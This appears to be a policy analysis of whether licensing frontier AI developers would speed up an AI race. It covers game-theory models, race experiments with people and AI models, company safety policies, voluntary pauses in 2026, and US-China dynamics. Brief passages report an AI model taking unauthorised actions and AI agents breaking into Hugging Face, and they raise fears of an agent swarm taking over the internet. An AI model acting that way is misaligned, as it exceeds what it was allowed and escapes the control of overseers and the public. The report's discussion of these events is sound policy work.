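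Fudenberg and Koh's model offers critics of licensing the most support. Suppose the law makes one firm pace and leaves the other free. With a hazard of 0.9, the free firm earns 0.417 by racing and 0.40 by pacing, so it races. The danger is the same as in an open race, because it depends only on the leader. The restrained firm earns 0.256, about a quarter less than if it had raced too. Worse, if both firms had been pacing voluntarily, each deterred by the other's threat to race, the law would remove one of those threats and start a race.

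When one state is ahead, a pause by the leader alone can make catastrophe less likely but also make the laggard more likely to win. Suppose that the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model has an 88% chance of winning when both sides follow the same policy, and that C is 2. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the other side does, and the laggard prefers to race. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, down from 15% if both race, and the laggard's chance of winning is 38%, up from 12%.

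The claim that licensing causes races assumes that someone speeds up in response to the licence, and these models give that assumption only limited support. In every example in the table where everyone is already racing, restraining one party makes its rivals slow down or continue at the same speed. Rivals speed up only under particular conditions, such as when the prize is small, as in Gan's model, or when the law disrupts a voluntary slowdown. The models do support the separate worry that an unrestrained rival will overtake the restrained party, which is a good reason to want the rule to cover other countries.

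### What a real licence would add

Most of these models represent a rule as a number and assume that everyone obeys it. Only Han and colleagues include a chance of getting caught, and none of the models includes paying for inspectors or going to court. Enforcement matters because, as Gan notes, a lab that secretly speeds up while the others comply improves its odds. By the payoff formula, a lab that goes back to a 50% research share while two rivals keep to 0.06% raises its expected payoff by about 40%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from about 6% to about 40%.

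In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm example, a firm that races without ever being discovered gains only about 4%, compared with 40% in Gan's model. The gain is larger in Gan's model because there is a large prize for arriving early and the rule nearly halts everyone's development. This matters for enforcement because the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from hiding. With an even chance of detection, a penalty of 9% of the firm's value would deter a firm that gains 4%, but a firm that gains 40% would have to face losing more than 80% of its value. A very strict licence in a market with one big winner is therefore much harder to enforce than a mild one between firms that can share the market.

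These models also don't let developers relocate. Gan's three labs stay in one industry, and the number of teams in the 2013 model never changes in response to a law. If a licensed developer could move to a country without the rule, a common rule would become one-sided. In the two-firm example, that would raise the hazard from zero back to 0.9. How likely developers are to move depends on the costs of moving chips, staff and customers, which the equations leave out.

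The mathematical models also handle concealment by licensed companies poorly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lag is the same for both firms and neither can change it. A real licensee could lengthen its own lag by withholding a finished AI model and reporting a weaker one. It could also use the hidden AI model to speed up its research, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model earns money and creates danger only after release. If firms could do both, there would probably be less room for pacing than the lag of 0.61 suggests.

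## How do AI companies act when they believe a rival is gaining?

Whether a licence would make developers speed up depends on how they respond to each other, and the mathematical models had to assume much of that behaviour. Researchers have since observed people, and then AI models, in small artificial races. The companies' own safety policies also set out what they may do if a rival is less careful, and in the second half of 2026 some companies slowed down without any law requiring it.

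### A race between paid strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took the company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. The unsafe move also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

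At the end of the race, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Races lasted nine rounds on average under these rules. The table shows the points each player could expect from a nine-round race if both players always made the same choice, alongside what participants did from the second round on.

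| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Share of moves that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, both players did slightly better by racing. At 60% and 90%, both did far better if both played safe, but more than half of their moves were still unsafe. Unsafe play is tempting because, against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even at the 90% maximum, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99 while leaving the rival with about 9.

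Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. They had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would show in their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the 10% group, which was added later, people played unsafely somewhat more often.

The rival's previous move seemed to matter more. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had just played unsafe. If a player was otherwise equally likely to play safe or unsafe, doubling the odds means playing unsafe two times out of three. But Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and it's weaker in the regression they had planned. That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In it, the odds rise by only about a third for a player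 who had just played safe, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still, because the results don't consistently show that falling behind makes people reckless. Players who had just made a safe move were more likely to switch to an unsafe one the further behind they were, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The estimates suggest that players who had just made an unsafe move were more likely to make another if they were ahead.

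The most interesting result for licensing is that players copied their rivals. If people tend to answer restraint with restraint, a rule that visibly slows one competitor might lead the other to slow down too, rather than speed up. But the experiment is weak evidence for this. Every participant had a rival, so it can't show how much competition itself added to the risks people took. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a company whose AI model harmed the public would suffer only part of the damage and may have less reason to be careful.

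### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves 22% and 33% of the time. People made them 56% of the time, near the middle. Individual people differed from each other far more than repeated runs of one model did.

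Like people, Claude Sonnet 5 responded mostly to the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano responded mostly to the gap in progress. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it that it was running a company with a high appetite for risk, it played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

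It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. In the most thorough test of this, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are therefore some evidence of how particular models respond to particular instructions, but hardly any evidence of what company executives would do.

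### Role-playing the whole contest

Larger simulations give people more than two choices. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

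The facilitators recalled that companies usually ended up racing and that, while the companies stressed safety to governments, they often gave it low priority internally. Teams stole each other's models and secrets in nearly every game. They usually cooperated only when a government made them, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

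Supporters of licensing can point out that companies in the games rarely restrained themselves until a government stepped in, while critics can point to the cheating that followed agreements. But the 43 games aren't independent observations of the world, because the designers built the game around a race and intended it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The findings also come from the memories of the people who ran it. A game like this can reveal moves that a planner might overlook, such as a losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, but we can't use it to estimate how likely those moves are.

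### What company policies allow when a rival is less careful

Real companies have put some of their intentions in writing. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards they call for. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of a revision in April 2025, includes a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

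- It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI says it needs the clause to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The logic seems to be that withholding a dangerous ability protects nobody once it is available elsewhere. The question was still hypothetical at the time, since OpenAI's most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm even without safeguards, according to its *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, nonetheless objected to the clause. It's unclear whether OpenAI has ever used it. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance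 Framework*, which describes how the company meets new legal requirements, still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

The conditions are stricter than the headline version of the clause suggests, but they still tie each company's safeguards to those of the least careful developer. If three companies adopt the same clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, the clause allows all three to lower their own, provided they stay somewhat above the fourth's.

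Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would delay developing or releasing models that could pose catastrophic risks. Early in 2026 Anthropic added an exception. It will now hold such models back only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which quotes the wording from the news site Axios. The Next Web, in a timeline of the company's year, also counts this as a weakening of the pledge.

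Anthropic's exception is easier to trigger than OpenAI's, because Anthropic only has to believe that a competitor has nearly caught up, even if nobody has released anything dangerous. Dario Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise is therefore most likely to lapse in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest. The leader in the early mathematical model behaves in much the same way, dropping precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

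Both clauses support part of the critics' case, since they show that two leading companies reserved the right to be less careful because of what others do. They also support licensing, because a law that set minimum safeguards would stop a domestic rival from triggering either clause, and a company bound by it could not go below the minimum even if its own policy allowed it. A release from abroad could still put pressure on companies, which would presumably lobby the regulator in response.

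### Slowing down alone

Later in 2026, the companies acted more cautiously than these clauses would suggest. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The pause followed two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. Both companies were reacting to their own models' behaviour, so these pauses are weak evidence of how they respond to rivals, but they do show that competition at the frontier doesn't rule out stopping for a few weeks.

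In September Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

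The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The steps that would slow it down required joint action, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

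By the end of November, Anthropic was doing more on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation and announced voluntary measures to go with it. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the long initial phase of learning from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making the model act as people intend). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, but the wait doesn't apply to safety work.

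Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it is large compared with the gaps between companies. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead American developers usually have over Chinese ones, which is at most 6 to 12 months. But it looks small compared with the time safety research might need. In the first essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that.

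A six-week delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks in a year, its average speed over that year would still be about 1.8 times the earlier speed. Delaying one training run would probably slow progress less than that, because researchers could still improve existing models and test new methods.

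Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. The company therefore accepts about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it says it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. It calls the voluntary wait an experiment, so the figure may change, but this comparison is about as close as anyone has come to measuring, from inside a company, how a rule that binds only one developer differs from one that binds them all.

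The heads of several rivals had joined the September calls for slower development, but their companies kept launching products. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager had spoken in September of seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. On 29 September OpenAI presented a large range of new products, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently. Sam Altman said the same day that the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

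None of this shows anyone taking advantage of Anthropic's restraint. Companies prepare releases months ahead, and Google's came before the training delay was announced. There is also little sign of anyone following Anthropic's example. Amodei argues that examples do spread. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it concerns practices that help with hiring, whereas a slower training schedule may appeal less to ambitious engineers.

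### What six companies signed at the White House

The industry did reach one collective agreement that autumn. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of controls that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

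1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

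The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The third layer, the outside audit, has another weakness. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a lax control that works as designed would pass.

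The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development or say what happens if a signatory's rival breaks its word, and for a race this is the more important omission. None of the four layers affects the clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic relax their policies. Even within the United States, the accord doesn't cover every company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

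The accord is better seen as an agreement to be inspected than to slow down. Inspection could still matter, since mutual restraint depends on rivals being able to tell when one of them stops holding back. But the auditors and evaluators report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell its competitors or the government what they found.

### Real caution, or incumbents protecting themselves?

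People who distrust Anthropic explain its behaviour differently. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related charge after the second essay. He argued that regulation designed for frontier companies, which can afford large legal teams, would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would supervise the officials holding a kill switch.

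*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, makes the most detailed case against taking the delay at face value. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay made it news. No outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It could not have sold the postponed model for months anyway, and meanwhile it launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

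The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, as the blog partly concedes. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did move something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 appears to have been a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks. Amodei later wrote that the decision had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. A year earlier, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the industry journalist Reed Albergotti had concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". His article sets out both sides of the quarrel with Sacks.

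The charge of self-protection fits some proposals better than others. Mandatory audits and risk reports cost a large company relatively little but could be a heavy burden on a small one. By contrast, a compulsory wait before a model can help build its successor would most affect companies that already use AI heavily in their own development, such as Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems. A start-up like Argil that isn't building frontier models would presumably not have to wait at all. But if every developer has to wait equally long, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and newcomers would find it harder to reach the frontier.

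It's unclear whether investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, which suggests they didn't, but the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it.

A company can be both sincere and self-interested, and sincere people can still make a race worse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. His deeper objection is that by staying near the front to set a good example, Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Amodei writes that the example works better from the lead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

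On balance, the record suggests limited caution more than mere marketing. Anthropic has held back for weeks and sometimes months, roughly equal to or less than the lead it thought it had, and its policy allows it to stop holding back once that lead is gone. January 2027 will offer a better test, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If a rival is clearly ahead by then, an extension would be hard to explain as marketing.

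## Would China speed up if the United States licensed its developers?

An American licensing requirement would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Opponents of licensing are usually thinking of these companies when they warn of a race, and they often assume that China would speed up in response.

But China could also continue at the same pace and close the gap because American developers had slowed down, or it could slow down too. Licensing would have made the race faster only if China sped up.

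| Chinese response | What would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | Spending, hiring or frontier training rises above its earlier trend, or Beijing relaxes a safety rule and cites the American delay | New chips or a technical breakthrough |
| Carries on | Chinese models improve at the old rate while the gap shrinks | An acceleration that hasn't reached a finished model yet |
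| Slows down | Beijing adds tests or limits, or companies postpone training they could afford | Chinese companies have less American work to copy, so they slow down without choosing to |

A shrinking gap would fit either of the first two rows, so observers would have to compare China's own rate of progress before and after the American law to tell whether China had sped up.

### How large is the American lead?

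The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months in *How to pace the US frontier*. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic estimated a lead of "at least several months" and called such figures necessarily uncertain. Dario Amodei later put it at no more than 6 to 12 months. Neither paper explains the method behind its estimate.

Researchers usually estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones by counting the months between an American model first reaching some score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. The result depends on the test and covers only models that outsiders can examine. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so a comparison of public models would have missed it. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies also seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves.

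Other estimates compare scores directly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that the performance gap fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the leading models improve. A two-point gap is worth two months if they gain one point a month on a test, but eight months if they gain a quarter of a point a month. The index is also from 2025, so it is weak evidence of the current gap.

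### If American companies stopped

The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. This is longer than America's lead because China's progress would slow without new American work to learn from. Much of that progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and from algorithms that Americans discovered.

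Together, the two estimates imply how much the group thinks new American work helps China. If both countries now advance at the same speed, China would cover a gap of 4 to 8 months in 4 to 8 months at its present speed. If it would take 12 months without new American work, China's speed would fall to between a third and two-thirds of what it is now.

A licence would probably slow American companies rather than stop them. Suppose they continue at a fraction u of their normal speed, and the help that China gets from them shrinks in proportion. The number of months until China draws level is then

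T = 12 / (1 − u).

At half speed the formula gives two years, and at 80% of normal speed it gives five. The size of the lead doesn't affect the result, because closing a bigger lead in the same one year would mean that China depends less on American help and advances faster alone.

So far this assumes that China carries on. If Beijing reacted by raising the home-grown part of its speed by half, the formula would become

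T = 12 / (1.5 − u).

| American speed | Months for China to draw level if it carries on | Months if it speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 12 | 8 |
| Half of normal | 24 | 12 |
| 80% of normal | 60 | 17 |

On these numbers, which are only illustrative, China speeding up matters most when the American slowdown is mild. If the United States halted completely, China would catch up fairly soon whether or not it sped up. Under a light licence, the United States could keep its lead for years if China kept its current pace, but for less than a year and a half if China sped up.

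A more basic objection to the estimate of a year is that a halt would stop new American discoveries, but Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models until they caught up. Their dependence on American work would slow them most after that, when they had nothing left to copy. So China might catch up in less than a year but take much longer to pull clearly ahead. Cutting off Chinese access to American models would make catching up take longer.

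As a fallback, the forecasters suggest that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Washington might not notice in time, because their estimate of the lead has a range of four months, a third of the year they hope to gain.

They also argue that racing may not preserve the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a major state's spies, so China could obtain a superhuman AI model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. In the group's worked example, the source of the 75% racing risk in Gan's model, regulation that still keeps the United States ahead lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40%. Both figures are illustrative, but they show why the group would accept a smaller lead in exchange for time.

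### How much of China's progress is its own?

The case for independent Chinese progress starts with DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo cites DeepSeek, along with Huawei's work on a domestic chip supply chain, as a sign of how hard it is to stop Chinese companies from keeping pace.

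Others see the same model as evidence that China depends on Western AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on Western models' outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that China has world-class talent, but quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described this practice, known as distillation, as a shortcut that saves Chinese laboratories from building their own sources of training data. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with the companies it accuses.

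The same argument arose again in 2026. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and claimed world-class results on several tests, and American officials accused the company of distillation. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but said the practice was widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Three American security agencies made a broader accusation on 8 September, and the ministry responded the next day (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

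This evidence doesn't show how fast China would move alone. We would expect Chinese models to stay a few months behind whether their makers were copying American work or inventing everything themselves with fewer chips. A Chinese model that beat every American one at something important would be stronger evidence that China could advance on its own, because its makers could not have copied that ability. Until one appears, it seems reasonable to think that American work helps China a good deal, but the range of a third to two-thirds is still a guess.

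### Does China have any speed in reserve?

Chinese developers may have little room to speed up in response to American licensing, because they are short of chips and licensing would not give them more. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage of compute a main constraint on their progress.

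If limited access to chips holds China back as firmly as many supporters of export controls believe, China can't speed up much in response to American licensing. This weakens the common position that chips hold China back but licensing would make it speed up. China could still overtake the United States if American development slowed down for long enough.

China does have an obvious reserve in the computing power it now uses to serve customers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing mainly through deployment, by spreading cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. If Beijing decided that the frontier mattered more, it could order some of that computing power moved to research. That policy change would be visible, and would be one of the better signs that China had begun to race.

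*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also suggests that Americans may have misread China's priorities, although it traces their fears to a real 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. President Xi Jinping has also repeatedly urged officials to master the core technologies. But China could want to lead in AI and still put most of its effort into AI for factories and phones rather than superintelligence.

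All of this describes China's behaviour while the United States is ahead and moving fast. We can't infer from it what Beijing would do if an American slowdown brought the lead within reach, because the prospect of winning might change its priorities. Triolo thinks American controls and talk of a decisive victory are turning the arms race into a self-fulfilling prophecy. If he is right, China's response to a licence would depend partly on what else Washington was doing.

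### Should the United States protect its lead before it regulates?

Anthropic argued in May for a much larger lead, of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Under its proposal, the government would tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic said a close race would push companies to release models before adequate safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a wide lead would give democracies time to write rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China.

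The plan is compatible with licensing in principle, because the lead would come from denying inputs to China and American companies could obey a strict licence at the same time. The difficulty is that Beijing would have to accept a growing disadvantage and cooperate with the country imposing it. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what such cooperation would even look like, in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, criticised the reasoning behind the plan and accused Anthropic of dogmatism in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

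Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the chip entrepreneur Michael Hochberg think that agreed limits would be a trap. They say China favours limits partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce the rules while the Communist Party would not. They also say that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They conclude that the United States should deny China as much technology as possible and go as fast as it can.

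Dodge and Hochberg draw their evidence about intentions from trade agreements, Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control. These cases show that states sometimes cheat, which is a good reason to demand strong inspection. They don't show that China would cheat on an AI agreement whose failure might threaten the Party's rule. Dodge and Hochberg answer that inspection is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraud campaign, and nobody can inspect computing time, model weights or talent. But their plan requires the United States to track chips, cloud access and skilled people around the world. If governments can do that well enough to hold China back, they can probably learn something about large training projects too. According to a note at the end of the article, which opposes agreed limits on AI, Claude largely wrote the part containing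 their argument.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the whole debate starts from a mistake. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense, he argues, only under three assumptions:

- Extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Regulation slows innovation considerably.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

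Abiri rejects all three. AI capabilities spread within months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Good rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. And a country that removes safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls, no matter who builds the technology first. If every country removes safeguards to get ahead, they all end up less safe, which he compares to mutually assured destruction.

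He also documents who makes the argument. In submissions to the Trump administration in 2025, OpenAI warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". These quotations show that the argument is politically useful to companies that want fewer rules, but not that it is false.

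Abiri's evidence that the gap is shrinking can also support the other side. A lead of only a few months may not be worth much sacrifice, but a licence that delays models by a few months could erase it. The right conclusion depends on what a country loses by being second for a while. If AI progress is gradual and the laggard can recover, the loss is modest. But if the first country to automate AI research can pull away for good, even a short delay could be decisive, and Abiri's historical evidence about how fast software spreads would be a poor guide.

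### What the two governments said in autumn 2026

In May, after President Trump visited China, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold an official dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). But on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes his remark and calls for the two governments to discuss a slowdown.

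Four days later, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Trump rejected it the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). But he said some "guardrails" were possible (Mint, *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, but he also wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

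Beijing objected mainly to the parts of Amodei's essay about China, where he called for continued restrictions on chips. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a Cold War playbook. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. So Chinese officials rejected Amodei and the chip controls, but did not reject the idea that advanced AI is dangerous.

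China's state media had already hinted at conditions for a deal. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long post about Anthropic. The Center for American Progress describes what appears to be the same post. By its account, CCTV wanted the two sides to separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and said that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it must first prove that they worked equally well against its own companies.

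An American licence would partly meet the second condition. That is a reason to think China might respond with regulation of its own, contrary to Bessent's view that the United States can't move because China won't. The condition could, though, be a debating point that Beijing would replace with another once Washington had met it. The United States could test this more easily than it could negotiate a treaty, by requiring outside audits of its own companies and seeing whether China followed.

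Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi said AI must always remain under human control, which is consistent with Trump's account but doesn't confirm it.

The two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where China used "AI". China's Foreign Ministry included the agreement in an eight-point consensus (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit (Hürriyet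 Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

Neither announcement mentions slowing down. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and officials who later negotiate limits would have someone to call. But neither government would learn about the other's unreleased models unless the other chose to report them, so neither could be sure from the hotline that the other was holding back.

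### Has either country changed its pace because the other regulated?

No public evidence shows that China has sped up for this reason. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and they didn't persuade Washington that it could be more careful. In 2025, Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI safeguards, calling them a threat to American leadership. But China's rules mainly cover services offered to the public, so American officials had little reason to think they would slow China down.

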